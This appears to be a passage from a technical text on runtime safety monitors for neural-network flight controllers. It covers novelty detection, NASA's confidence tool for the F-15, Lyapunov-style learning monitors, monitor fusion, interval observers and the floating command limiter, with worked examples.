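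The improvement is large, but its size depends on how many flights the team chose to make outside the domain. The monitor would have had much less to remove in an operation that rarely left the domain. Even when every condition was satisfied, the network missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, which is a lot for a system meant to protect people on a landing pad.

For the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. When they analysed the recordings, they found that brightness, saturation and entropy had hardly changed, but the edge measure completely separated the blurred images, which scored at most 0.01, from the others, which scored at least 0.1. The monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test what would happen if the monitor aborted a landing.

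### When every input is in range

Checking each quantity against its own limits misses unusual combinations. Suppose engineers trained a flight controller on gentle flying, with airspeeds from 75 to 125 metres a second and angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) from 1 to 11 degrees. In level flight the two are linked, because a slow aircraft needs a larger angle to stay up. The training data therefore form a narrow band, from slow flight at large angles to fast flight at small ones. If the aircraft then enters a hard turn at 115 metres a second and 9 degrees, both values are well within their ranges, but the training data don't include that combination.

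The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a combination is. First express each reading as a number of standard deviations from its average, $z_1$ for airspeed and $z_2$ for angle of attack. If $\rho$ is the correlation between them, the distance $d$ is given by

$$d^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the airspeed averages 100 metres a second and the angle averages 6 degrees, with standard deviations of 10 and 2 and a correlation of −0.9. In the hard turn, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are both 1.5, so $d^2 = 45$ and the distance is 6.7. In level flight at the same airspeed, the angle is 3 degrees, so $z_2$ is −1.5 and the distance is 1.5. A monitor with a limit of 4 would accept level flight and flag the turn.

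An engineer who knows about this link could write it into the operating domain, since EASA's definition allows the range of one parameter to depend on another. That works for a few well-understood pairs, but the interceptor drone's flight network has 114 inputs, which make 6,441 pairs, too many for engineers to write a rule for each.

### The smallest sphere around normal flight

The Mahalanobis distance draws an ellipse around the data, which fits badly if the data form a curve or several clusters. Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, proposed a more flexible detector, support vector data description, for the F-15 programme. It learns a boundary from normal flight alone, which helps when nobody can list every way an aircraft might break. *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine* (2025) adds that such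 methods need no strong assumptions about the distribution of the data.

The method looks for the smallest sphere that contains all the nominal records $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, each of which is a list of readings at one moment. With centre $a$ and radius $R$, the problem is

$$\min_{R,\,a} \; R^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \leq R^2 \;\text{ for every } i$$

To solve it, the program gives each record a weight $\alpha_i \geq 0$, called a Lagrange multiplier. The weights add up to 1, and the centre is the weighted average $a = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$. Most of the weights are zero. The records with positive weights lie on the surface of the sphere, and the monitor has to keep only those records.

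An ordinary sphere would not help with the hard turn, because a sphere large enough to hold the whole band of level flight would also contain the turn. The method therefore measures similarity with a Gaussian kernel, $K(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/s^2)$, which equals 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. This is equivalent to moving the data into another space and fitting the sphere there. In the original space, the boundary can then bend around the data. A new record $z$ counts as normal if

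$$1 - 2\sum_i \alpha_i K(z, x_i) + \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j K(x_i, x_j) \leq R^2$$

Only the middle term depends on $z$, so in practice the test measures how close the new record is to the stored ones.

The width $s$ determines how far the detector generalises from its examples. Suppose it has just two nominal records of a single reading, at −1 and 1, each weighted one half. If $s = 1$, then $R^2$ is 0.49 and a new reading of 0 gives 0.77, so the monitor flags it. If $s = 3$, then $R^2$ is 0.18 and the same reading gives 0.03, so the monitor accepts it. Either result can be right, depending on whether the aircraft is safe between the two familiar conditions, which the designer has to determine.

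A designer can also reduce the number of alarms by accepting points up to a chosen distance outside the boundary. A common variant instead tightens the boundary by letting some nominal training records fall outside the sphere, with a penalty, usually written $C$, for each unit of excess. Without this allowance, one bad training record can greatly enlarge the sphere.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector in a simulator of the F-15. Each record held four sensor readings (including speed, altitude and angle of attack) and three errors in the estimated aerodynamic derivatives. They fitted the boundary to 800 records from 40 seconds of normal flight. They then simulated two failures, each about five seconds into a ten-second run. In one, the left stabilator locked at 3 degrees, and in the other, the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty score peaked after each failure, with a higher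 peak for the damaged aileron.

This shows only that the method responds to two serious failures. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and 40 seconds of flight cover a tiny part of what an F-15 does. A detector based on so little normal flight data would probably also flag an ordinary climb to a new altitude.

More nominal data would help, but computing the boundary would then take more computation. According to Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, the computation required by the original method grows with the cube of the number of records, $n$, so ten times the data require a thousand times the computation. Liu's version splits the problem into parts and combines the results. Its computation grows roughly as $n^{3/2}\log n$, so the same increase in data requires about 40 times the computation.

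If a network learns online, designers must also decide what an alarm should do. Bad data can change the network's weights as well as its next output, which is a reason to keep unfamiliar data out. But the F-15's network was meant to learn from damage, and data from a damaged aircraft are always unfamiliar, so a filter that blocked everything new would have prevented that learning. In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) used the size and duration of the novelty to distinguish brief disturbances from lasting failures. Their filter held back the disturbances and let data from the failures through to the network.

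### Newer detectors

Some faults, like the jammed stabilator in steady flight, show up mainly in how the aircraft responds to commands. Newer detectors therefore monitor how the state changes from one moment to the next.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks, including the lunar lander and several walking robots. The four faults tested were noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. The paper's own detector learns to predict the next state from the current state and the command, and to predict the current state from the next one. It combines the two predictions into a score, compares the score with its usual value at that point in a run, and averages the result over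 20 steps.

The main measure was the probability that a faulty time step scores higher than a fault-free one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new detector reached 0.958, while the Mahalanobis distance, which uses only the current state, reached 0.827. When set to detect 95 per cent of faulty steps, the new detector gave false alarms on 12.8 per cent of fault-free steps, the lowest rate of the 15 detectors.

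Mittag and colleagues also removed parts of their detector to see which ones mattered. The backward model, the most original part, brought no measurable benefit, and they recommend leaving it out. Including the command added only 0.010 to the score. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040, but 20 steps take 0.4 seconds for a controller that updates 50 times a second, and the simulated airplane in the ARCH competition left its safe region in 0.7 seconds. The simplified detector is close to the model-error check that follows from a reachability proof, except that its model comes from data and its alarm limit is not based on any proof.

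Results on damaged drones are worse. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses statistical methods from particle physics to detect chipped propeller blades. At 80 per cent detection, its false-alarm rate was 20.4 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent for an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal data and flags whatever it reproduces badly. At 95 per cent detection, the rates were 69.4 and 91.2 per cent. The paper also reports detecting 10 per cent blade damage in 93.0 per cent of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless the test conditions differed, so a designer should plan for the higher false-alarm rates. The paper describes 20.4 per cent as acceptable where a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. That may be true for a warning to inspect the propellers after landing, but it is unlikely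 to be true for a monitor that takes control away from the network.

*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) instead uses a monitor that stores examples of unsafe flight. The monitor predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and warns the pilot if that state is too close to the nearest unsafe example. In 500 test flights, with 50 simulated failures as the stored examples, the proportion of failures without a timely warning stayed below the limit the user had set. A mathematical guarantee supports that limit, but only for failures that resemble the stored ones, and it does not cover false alarms.

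### Unfamiliar but safe, familiar but wrong

All input monitors rely on the assumption that a network works well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones. When this assumption is wrong, a monitor may raise a false alarm on an unfamiliar input that the network handles well, or raise no alarm on a familiar input that the network handles badly.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how often each happens. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against an approved approach path. Another compared four image properties with the training data, much as the German monitor did. A third monitored values inside the network. In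 the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong results that got through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| operating domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| network's internal values | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
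| all three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the number of undetected errors fell by almost half, but the monitors also discarded 39 per cent of the images that the network had handled correctly, and the remaining results were only slightly more reliable than before. The two input monitors did little better than discarding images at random. The network still gave correct results for more than three quarters of the images outside the approved approach path.

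A similar monitor did much better in the German flights, probably because they went far beyond the limits, to heights and camera angles at which the network failed. An operating-domain monitor is most useful where the network's performance drops sharply at the boundary. Designers can check for such a drop by testing the network on both sides of each limit before setting that limit.

When Dario and colleagues corrupted the images, the monitor of image properties rejected many more of them, but was not always more useful. It rejected every image with medium or strong random noise, even though the network still handled 40 per cent of the medium-noise images correctly. With medium "frosted" blur, the monitor caught only about one error in six.

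Familiar inputs that the network gets wrong are the more dangerous case, because nothing warns the crew. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap inside the operating domain. A gap in the data is a region with too few training examples, which a novelty detector can find. A gap in the model is a region where the network had examples but did not learn them properly, so the inputs look normal. For monitoring purposes, the F-15's nozzle error counts as a gap in the model, because the speeds and altitudes of the 1999 flights could all have matched the training data.

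A monitor can find such errors only if it examines the network's response as well as its inputs, for instance through confidence intervals on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for a network that locates the runway. The system discards the network's answer if the network has not found enough of the image features that matter for the task, even if the image looks ordinary.

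## Monitoring the network's confidence, learning and stability

Besides checking the inputs, a monitor can estimate how far the network's output might be from the correct value. If the network learns in flight, the monitor can also check whether the weights are converging and whether the aircraft flies better as a result.

### NASA's confidence tool

Training normally produces one set of weights, and nothing in the network's output indicates how well the data support them. Gupta and Schumann, in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, describe a NASA tool that draws a band around the output of the F-15's learning network. The correct output should lie inside the band with a probability of 95 per cent. The method is Bayesian, which means that it gives a probability to every possible set of weights instead of choosing one. The calculation has five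 steps:

1. Start with a broad probability distribution over the weights, usually centred on zero.
2. For each training record, raise the probability of the weights that predict it well and lower the probability of the others.
3. Approximate the result by a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around the trained weights.
4. Work out how much the output varies when the weights vary in this way, and add the variance of the noise in the data.
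5. Draw the band 1.96 standard deviations above and below the output, which covers 95 per cent of a normal distribution.

In its standard form, the variance of the output for an input $x$ is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \sigma_n^2 + g(x)^T A^{-1} g(x), \qquad A = \alpha I + \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^T$$

Here $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise, $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the inputs in the training records, and $g(x)$ lists how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. The matrix $A$ measures how firmly the data fix the weights, and its inverse describes the remaining uncertainty about them. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the starting distribution holds the weights near zero. The F-15's pitch network was a weighted sum of its inputs, so for that network $g(x)$ is the list of inputs.

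Suppose a network of this kind has two inputs, the pitch rate and the stick position, and its output is a correction in degrees. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees, so $\sigma_n^2 = 0.04$, and $\alpha = 1$. In 40 training records, the pitch-rate input is 1 and the stick input is 0, because the pilot has not touched the stick. The diagonal entries of $A$ are then 1,001 for the pitch-rate weight and 1 for the stick weight. If the next input is the same, the variance is $0.04 + 1/1001 = 0.041$ and the band is ±0.4 degrees. If the pilot moves the stick, so that both inputs are 1, the variance rises to 1.041 and the band to ±2.0 degrees. After another 40 records in which only the stick input is 1, the band is back to ±0.4 degrees.

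With a fixed noise variance, the band in this formula depends on which inputs the network has seen, not on whether its outputs were right. Records from before a failure also keep narrowing the band, even though the aircraft now behaves differently. A tool for a learning network therefore has to estimate the noise from recent errors, give old records less weight, or both.

The calculation is harder for larger networks. The quadrotor network from the verification competition has more than 9,000 weights, so $A$ would have more than 80 million entries. *Improved Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Networks With Bayesian Last Layer* describes a compromise in which only the final layer's weights have a probability distribution. The earlier layers stay fixed, and their outputs go into a weighted sum much like the one in the example. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) proved a confidence bound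 for nonlinear models that also uses an inverse matrix of this type and becomes very large far from the training data. The bound holds for any one input chosen in advance, but a flight controller's next input depends on its own earlier commands.

### The band in the F-15 simulator

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues ran the confidence tool in NASA's F-15 simulator at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75. The band was narrow in normal flight. They then simulated a canard failure, and at about the same time the pilot began a series of doublets, pushing the stick one way and then the other. These movements exposed the failure and gave the network errors to learn from, and the band became much wider. Later stick movements still changed the weights, but the band was much narrower by then.

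Gupta and Schumann report three shorter runs in which the pilot gave a command after 1.5 seconds. With a healthy aircraft, the network's output was small, and the band widened slightly before narrowing again. In the other two runs, a control surface jammed at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time, and both the output and the band were much larger. One of these jams brought the aircraft close to its stability limit, and the output showed large oscillations inside a very wide band.

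The tool therefore distinguished the dangerous run from the healthy one, but three runs are too few to choose an alarm limit. A simple limit on the band's width would also disengage the network just after a failure, when it is starting to learn the correction the aircraft needs. It would be more useful to require the band to narrow within a few seconds.

A narrow band means only that the records agree closely with one set of weights. With the F-15's nozzle error, thousands of consistent records would have produced a narrow band around a wrong value. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues add in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the tool cannot distinguish a local solution from the best one. Learning can stop where every small change to the weights increases the error, even though a very different set of weights would work much better. This problem affects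 networks with hidden layers but not a weighted sum that minimises squared error.

The band is also valid only if errors follow a normal distribution, but a jammed surface may push every error in the same direction. Even if the errors are normally distributed, 5 per cent of the correct values lie outside the band, an average of four every second for a network that produces 80 outputs a second.

Finally, a narrow band does not mean that the aircraft handles well. Gupta and colleagues compared the pitch response of a healthy simulated F-15 with that of a damaged one after the network had finished learning. The damaged aircraft had a lower damping ratio (0.63 instead of 1.1), so it would overshoot more, and a lower natural frequency (2.02 instead of 2.9 radians per second), so it would respond more slowly. Its delay was also longer, at 0.026 seconds instead of 0.005.

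### How the weights change

To judge whether an online-learning network is learning well, a monitor needs to know how its weights are supposed to change. Larson and colleagues give the rule for the F-15's networks, which in its usual form is

$$\dot{W} = -G\,(Z B_a + L\,|Z|\,W)$$

$W$ is the list of weights and $\dot{W}$ its rate of change. $B_a$ contains the network's preprocessed inputs. $Z$ is the learning signal, a weighted total of the tracking error (the difference between the desired and measured motion), its accumulated sum and its rate of change. $G$ sets the learning speed and $L$ the damping strength. The damping term uses the absolute value of $Z$ because otherwise the term would make the weights grow whenever $Z$ was negative.

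For one weight, suppose $G = 2$, $B_a = 1$, $L = 0.5$ and the learning signal stays at 0.1. Starting from zero, the weight falls at 0.2 per second, or 0.0025 per update. The damping grows with the weight and cancels the learning term when the weight reaches −2. The weight can therefore never exceed $|B_a|/L = 2$ in size, even if the error remains. With weaker damping of $L = 0.1$, the limit would be 10. The network could then correct larger errors, but a faulty learning signal could do more harm.

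The monitor should follow the tracking error and the weights together. If the error falls and the weights level off, learning is probably working. If the weights keep growing while the error stays large, the network is not learning a useful correction. Weights that keep growing while the aircraft flies well are harder to interpret.

Larson and colleagues give an example of that pattern. An engineering pilot tested the F-15's redesigned network in the simulator with no simulated failure. The pilot captured set pitch angles, rolled between bank angles and made 3 g turns, at both high and low dynamic pressure (the pressure of the oncoming air, which rises with speed). The aircraft handled well, but four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each test, though they remained much less than 1, and the yaw command grew too. When the pilot disengaged the network, the yaw rate changed by at most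 0.7 degrees per second and the sideways acceleration by at most 0.08 g, well below the pilots' limit of 0.5 g.

A monitor that sounded an alarm for any sustained growth would have given a false alarm in this test. It would be better to monitor each weight's share of the command, which is the weight multiplied by its current input. But the test did not show that the growth was harmless on a longer flight. A weight that grows by 0.01 a minute gains 0.1 in a ten-minute test, but 6 in a ten-hour flight unless the damping stops it. The monitor can divide the remaining margin by the rate of growth to estimate when a weight will reach its limit.

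Yaw limits that come from simulation need an extra margin. Larson and colleagues used a simulator to replay a pilot's recorded inputs from a flight with a jammed stabilator. The simulated aircraft's motion and most of the network's commands matched the flight very well, but the yaw command, which was very small, did not.

### When learning fails to converge

Good control can interfere with learning. Jacklin and colleagues explain that once a controller works well, its commands hardly change, so most of the variation in the measurements is noise. If the algorithm keeps learning, it may fit this noise and lose what it had learned about the aircraft. Engineers can pause the learning at times or deliberately add small movements to the commands, but both methods are difficult to verify. Jacklin and colleagues suggest using the confidence band to decide when learning should stop and restart. Another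 F-15 monitor stopped learning when the network's command reached a rate limit.

A network with many local solutions may also reach a different one each time it starts, depending on its starting weights. Restarting from the same tested weights would avoid this on the ground, but a pilot may engage the network mid-flight, when the aircraft is in a state that nobody tested. Learning must also be fast, since a damaged aircraft may need a useful correction within a few seconds. A higher learning gain $G$ speeds up learning, but if the gain is too high, the weights overshoot repeatedly and the commands may swing out of control.

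### Lyapunov-style monitors

Engineers can also apply the Lyapunov functions described earlier to learning, tracking the network's weights instead of the aircraft's motion. If every update reduces a Lyapunov function of the learning error, the weights approach the solution.

According to Larson and colleagues, a proof of this kind guarantees that the F-15's tracking error and weights stay bounded. Jacklin and colleagues point out that such an analysis gives neither the size of the final error nor the time taken to reach it, although a pilot with a damaged aircraft needs to know both. In *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (2005), Yerramalla proved that several types of network, including the type in the F-15's 2006 controller, converge within a bounded time. But those proofs apply to data that do not change, and the data from an aircraft that has just lost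 part of a wing change greatly from one moment to the next.

Liu and colleagues therefore computed Lyapunov-like functions while the network was learning. Their network, an earlier design for the F-15, was a self-organising map, which represents data by a set of linked points. When a new record arrives, the nearest points move towards it. The distance between the points and the data indicates how well the network represents the data. Liu and colleagues defined four functions of such distances because the learning rules can fail in different ways, and evaluated all four 20 times a second.

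Suppose a single point moves a tenth of the way towards the data at every time step, and a failure suddenly puts the data 2 units away. The monitored distance jumps to 2, then falls to about 0.01 after 50 steps. If the data keep moving away by 0.05 at every step, the distance levels off near 0.5 instead.

The two simulated F-15 failures from the novelty-detection test followed the first pattern. After the stabilator jam, the four functions rose sharply and then returned almost to zero within about 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. They took longer to return after the aileron damage. Liu and colleagues advise against relying on the network's output until the functions have come down.

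Strictly, any increase in the Lyapunov function breaks the Lyapunov condition, but an alarm on every increase would reject the network after every failure, including those it can handle. Yerramalla's method is a better basis for the alarm because it predicts from the size of a disturbance how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again. If the prediction is 50 cycles and the function is still high after 100, something is probably wrong.

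Unlike a proof before flight, a Lyapunov-style monitor covers only the network's learning so far. Even if the monitored value has been falling, the next update may not reduce it. A value near zero shows only that the network has represented its data, not that the aircraft is safe. If a faulty sensor supplies those data, the network may converge quickly to a harmful correction.

Liu and colleagues suggest switching the monitor off in flight conditions that a proof has shown to be safe, to save computing time. This is hard to justify for functions this simple, since a monitor is most useful when an assumption behind the proof has failed.

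The monitor also has to suit the way the network learns. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* found stability monitors unsuitable for a network that collects records in a buffer and learns from them in batches, because these monitors are designed to catch rapid changes after each record. For batch learning, the paper instead uses a "validity index", a confidence value attached to each output.

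### Combining several monitors

A pilot or an automatic switch can make little use of four separate curves. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) uses Dempster-Shafer theory to combine the Lyapunov-like monitors into one measure of belief. In this theory, each monitor's output is expressed as weights on the possible conclusions that add up to 1, and some of the weight can go to "don't know".

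Suppose one monitor assigns 0.6 to "stable", 0.1 to "unstable" and 0.3 to "don't know", and another assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies every pair of values. "Stable" collects the products in which both monitors support it, or one supports it and the other does not know:

$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.63$$

In the same way, "unstable" gets 0.11, and "don't know" gets $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. The remaining 0.17 comes from pairs that contradict each other. The rule discards this 0.17 and divides the other three values by their sum, 0.83, which gives 0.76 for "stable", 0.13 for "unstable" and 0.11 for "don't know".

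Discarding the conflict can lead to absurd results. Suppose the learning is either stable, slow or diverging. One monitor assigns a belief of 0.99 to "stable" and 0.01 to "slow", and another assigns 0.99 to "diverging" and 0.01 to "slow". Only "slow" has some belief from both monitors, so Dempster's rule gives it a combined belief of 1, although each monitor assigned it only 0.01.

Yerramalla and colleagues used a variant called Murphy's rule, which averages the monitors' values before it combines them. In this case, it gives almost exactly 0.5 each to "stable" and "diverging", which reflects the disagreement. In experiments with data from an adaptive flight control system, the combined monitor detected diverging learning.

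Averaging, however, can hide a single correct alarm. Suppose three monitors each give 0.8 to "stable", 0.1 to "unstable" and 0.1 to "don't know", while a fourth gives 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. Murphy's rule averages the four sets of values and combines the average with itself three times, which produces a belief of 0.91 in "stable" even though one monitor gives 0.9 to "unstable". If that monitor is the only one that responds to a certain kind of failure, the combined measure will miss it.

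Both rules also treat the monitors as independent. If the first monitor in the earlier example is counted twice, belief in "stable" rises from 0.6 to 0.82 without any new evidence. Monitors that read the same network and the same sensors share some of their evidence, so their combined confidence will tend to be too high.

Fuzzy rules are the main alternative, and researchers have also tried them on data from an F-15 simulator. An engineer writes rules such as "if the tracking error is high and the weights are growing fast, confidence is low". Each condition can be partly true. If an error counts as high to a degree of 0.7 and the growth as fast to a degree of 0.4, the rule applies to the smaller degree, 0.4. Another rule, "if the error is low, confidence is high", might apply to a degree of 0.3. If low confidence counts as 0.2 and high confidence as 0.9, the weighted average is

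$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9}{0.4 + 0.3} = 0.5$$

Reviewers can read and challenge such rules, and engineers can include one that gives any single monitor a veto. But the engineers choose the degrees and the values, so a result of 0.5 does not mean that the network is right half the time.

### Ensembles, conformal prediction and internal activations

Newer methods address some of the confidence tool's weaknesses. One is the ensemble, a group of networks, often about five, that engineers train on the same task from different starting weights. The monitor compares their outputs. Elevator commands between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees agree closely, whereas a range from −1 to 4 degrees suggests that at least some of the networks are wrong. These different starts may lead the networks to different local solutions, so an ensemble can expose a problem that the confidence tool misses. It cannot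 expose an error in the data that all the networks share, such as the F-15's nozzle error.

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past errors to bound new ones, without assuming that errors are normally distributed. Suppose engineers record the network's largest error on each of 99 calibration flights and sort the 99 values from smallest to largest. On a new flight of the same kind, the largest error will be no greater than the 95th value with a probability of at least 95 per cent, whatever the distribution of errors. The guarantee requires that the new flight could just as well have been one of the 99. A jammed stabilator breaks this condition unless the calibration flights included similar failures. Online learning also breaks it, because it changes the network after the calibration errors were recorded.

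Activation monitors record the patterns of neuron activity that normally occur during training and flag unfamiliar ones. The monitor of internal values in the runway test was of this general type, and it made the accepted results only slightly more reliable. That test used separate images, so rejecting one had no effect on the next. In closed-loop control, rejecting an output changes the command, the aircraft's motion and therefore the following inputs.

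Closed-loop evidence for confidence estimates is still limited. In NASA's simulations, the confidence tool ran while a learning network helped to fly the aircraft, but the tool only displayed the confidence band and did not limit or disengage the network. Joshi and Chowdhary (2021) built the uncertainty estimate into the controller. Their Bayesian network updates its final layer in real time and its inner layers more slowly from collected data. The design provides confidence intervals and guarantees that the tracking error stays bounded, but this does not guarantee that a monitor will detect every bad command.

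### Observers that predict the next state

An observer is a program that estimates a system's state from its measurements. An interval observer calculates lower and upper limits for each quantity instead of a single estimate, and a measurement outside the limits indicates a fault. *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) presented an interval observer for systems with neural networks and tested it on a car's adaptive cruise control. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) applied a similar method to a car's sideways position.

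*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to cover outside disturbances and sensor noise. Suppose the observer has estimated that a car's speed is between 19.9 and 20.1 metres a second. It calculates that, for any input consistent with that range, the network will command an acceleration between 0.5 and 0.7 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, allowing 0.02 for disturbances, the speed must be between 19.93 and 20.19. A reading of 20.4 would reveal a fault. The range has grown from 0.2 to 0.26, so the observer also uses each new measurement to keep it from growing indefinitely.

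The monitor detects faults by comparing the command that reaches the actuator with the range of commands the network could have produced, and by comparing the next measurement with its predicted range. It also checks safety by testing whether the whole predicted range lies inside the safe region. If part of the range lies outside, the car may be in danger or the range may be too wide.

Lan and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car that follows another, with a network of ten neurons in each hidden layer and a new command every 0.1 seconds. The results depended on the fault and on how tightly the observer could limit the network's output:

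| Simulated fault | Command check | Measurement check |
|---|---|---|
| actuator command wrong by up to 0.3 | detected with the tightest possible limits, missed with looser ones | not reported |
| position of the car ahead wrong by up to 5 metres | missed | detected |
| speed of the car ahead wrong by up to 1 metre a second | missed | detected |

The command check did not detect the sensor faults because the faults hardly changed the network's output. A designer who monitored only the commands would have concluded that nothing was wrong, even though the controller was using a false distance to the car ahead.

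The tightest limits require the program to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which took 0.006 seconds on average. That is a small part of the car's 0.1-second interval but nearly half of the F-15's 0.0125-second interval. A flight network may also be much larger. The simulated sensors were very accurate, with errors of at most 0.001. Noisier sensors would widen the ranges, so larger faults would go undetected.

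The command check has a more basic limitation for a network that learns in flight. It tests only whether the network could have produced the command that the actuator received, so a harmful command passes if it came from the network. Only the prediction of the next state can reveal the danger, and it covers only one time step, which was a tenth of a second in this test. Lan and colleagues left the response to an alarm to future work, so their simulations do not show whether a backup controller could have taken over in time.

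## Limiting commands and switching to a backup controller

An alarm alone does not stop a bad command. The F-15 team first relied on flight-envelope limits that all worked like the pitch-rate limit described earlier. According to Larson and colleagues, the network could stay engaged only at angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees, altitudes from 15,000 to 35,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.55 to 0.95. The limits on rotation and acceleration depended on which test envelope the pilot had selected. The narrower envelope allowed roll rates of up to 75 degrees a second, and the wider one allowed up to 300.

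### Why limits on motion acted too late

The engineers tested these limits in a simulator by making the network command a nose-up hardover. The monitor tripped at 6 g and disengaged the network as intended, but the aircraft was already rotating, and its momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did not trip. The team considered both results unacceptable.

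A simple calculation shows why a lower limit would not have solved the problem. Suppose the load on an aircraft must never exceed 5 g, and a hardover makes it rise by 20 g per second. The monitor needs 0.1 seconds to detect the problem and disengage the network, which adds 2 g. The aircraft's rotation then adds another 2 g before the backup controller can stop it. The monitor must therefore trip at

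$$5 - (20 \times 0.1) - 2 = 1 \text{ g}$$

An aircraft in straight and level flight is already at 1 g, so this monitor would disengage the network before any maneuver began. Halving the delay raises the trigger only to 2 g, which an aircraft reaches in an ordinary level turn at 60 degrees of bank. A monitor that checks the command avoids this problem because it can act before the load builds up.

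### The floating limiter

A low fixed limit on the network's command would have stopped the hardover, but it would also have blocked the large corrections that a damaged aircraft needs. The team's solution was the floating limiter, a window that follows the command slowly. Napolitano, Perhinschi and colleagues (2004), in *Addressing Control Research Issues Leading to Piloted Simulations*, give the equations. If $s_n$ is the command at step $n$, the upper and lower edges of the window are

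$$U_n = \min(s_n + \Delta,\; U_{n-1} + R\,\delta t), \qquad L_n = \max(s_n - \Delta,\; L_{n-1} - R\,\delta t)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the greatest distance between the command and either edge, $R$ is the fastest rate at which an edge can move outwards, and $\delta t$ is the time between steps. Inside the window the command can change as fast as the actuators allow. If it keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge, and the following happens:

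1. The limiter holds the command at the edge, so the command can now grow only as fast as the window drifts.
2. The limiter orders the network to stop learning. Otherwise the held-back command would leave a tracking error, and the learning rule would keep increasing the weights to remove it.
3. A persistence counter starts. It returns to zero if the command moves back inside the window.
4. If the command stays at the edge for the waiting time given earlier (0.10 seconds in pitch), the flight control computers disengage the network.

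The network commanded angular accelerations. In pitch, $\Delta$ was 52 degrees per second squared, and before any simulated failure the window drifted by only 1 degree per second squared each second. Suppose a fault makes the command jump from 0 to 300 degrees per second squared. The limiter lets 52 through immediately and 52.1 a tenth of a second later, when it disengages the network. If the aircraft followed the command exactly, with no correction from the feedback loop, its pitch rate would change by about 5 degrees per second in that time, compared with 30 without the limiter.

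A window this tight would have disengaged the network whenever it responded to a failure. The engineers therefore made the window drift faster for three seconds after they introduced a failure, and changed the rate again once the aircraft had settled. With the stabilator jammed at its normal position, the pitch window drifted at 50 degrees per second squared each second during those three seconds and at 90 afterwards.

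The floating limiter protects well against sudden faults but less well against slower ones. With the faster drift, the window moves by 90 degrees per second squared each second, so a command that grows by 80 never reaches its edge. A separate limit on the size of the command would stop it at 300 degrees per second squared, but only after 3.75 seconds. On the same assumptions as before, the pitch rate would pass 60 degrees per second after about 1.2 seconds, so the envelope limit would act first. By then the command would be nearly 100 degrees per second squared, about twice what the limiter lets through in a sudden hardover, and the aircraft might again overshoot.

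Larson and colleagues report that, in simulation, it held the peak during the sudden hardovers to about 2.3 g, close to what the pilots had asked for. They also calculated the loads on the airframe during rolls, tightening turns and roll reversals. They ran each manoeuvre repeatedly, inserting the hardover half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They wanted the loads to stay below 80 per cent of the design limit, leaving 20 per cent as a margin for errors in the model. The table gives two examples that start from level flight.

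| Failure before the hardover | Peak load with limiter | Peak load without limiter | Forward fuselage load without limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| canards move the wrong way | 2.5 g | 11 g | over 200% of design limit |
| left stabilator jams | 2.5 g | 8.5 g | over 150% of design limit |

With the limiter, the fuselage loads in both cases stayed well below 80 per cent.

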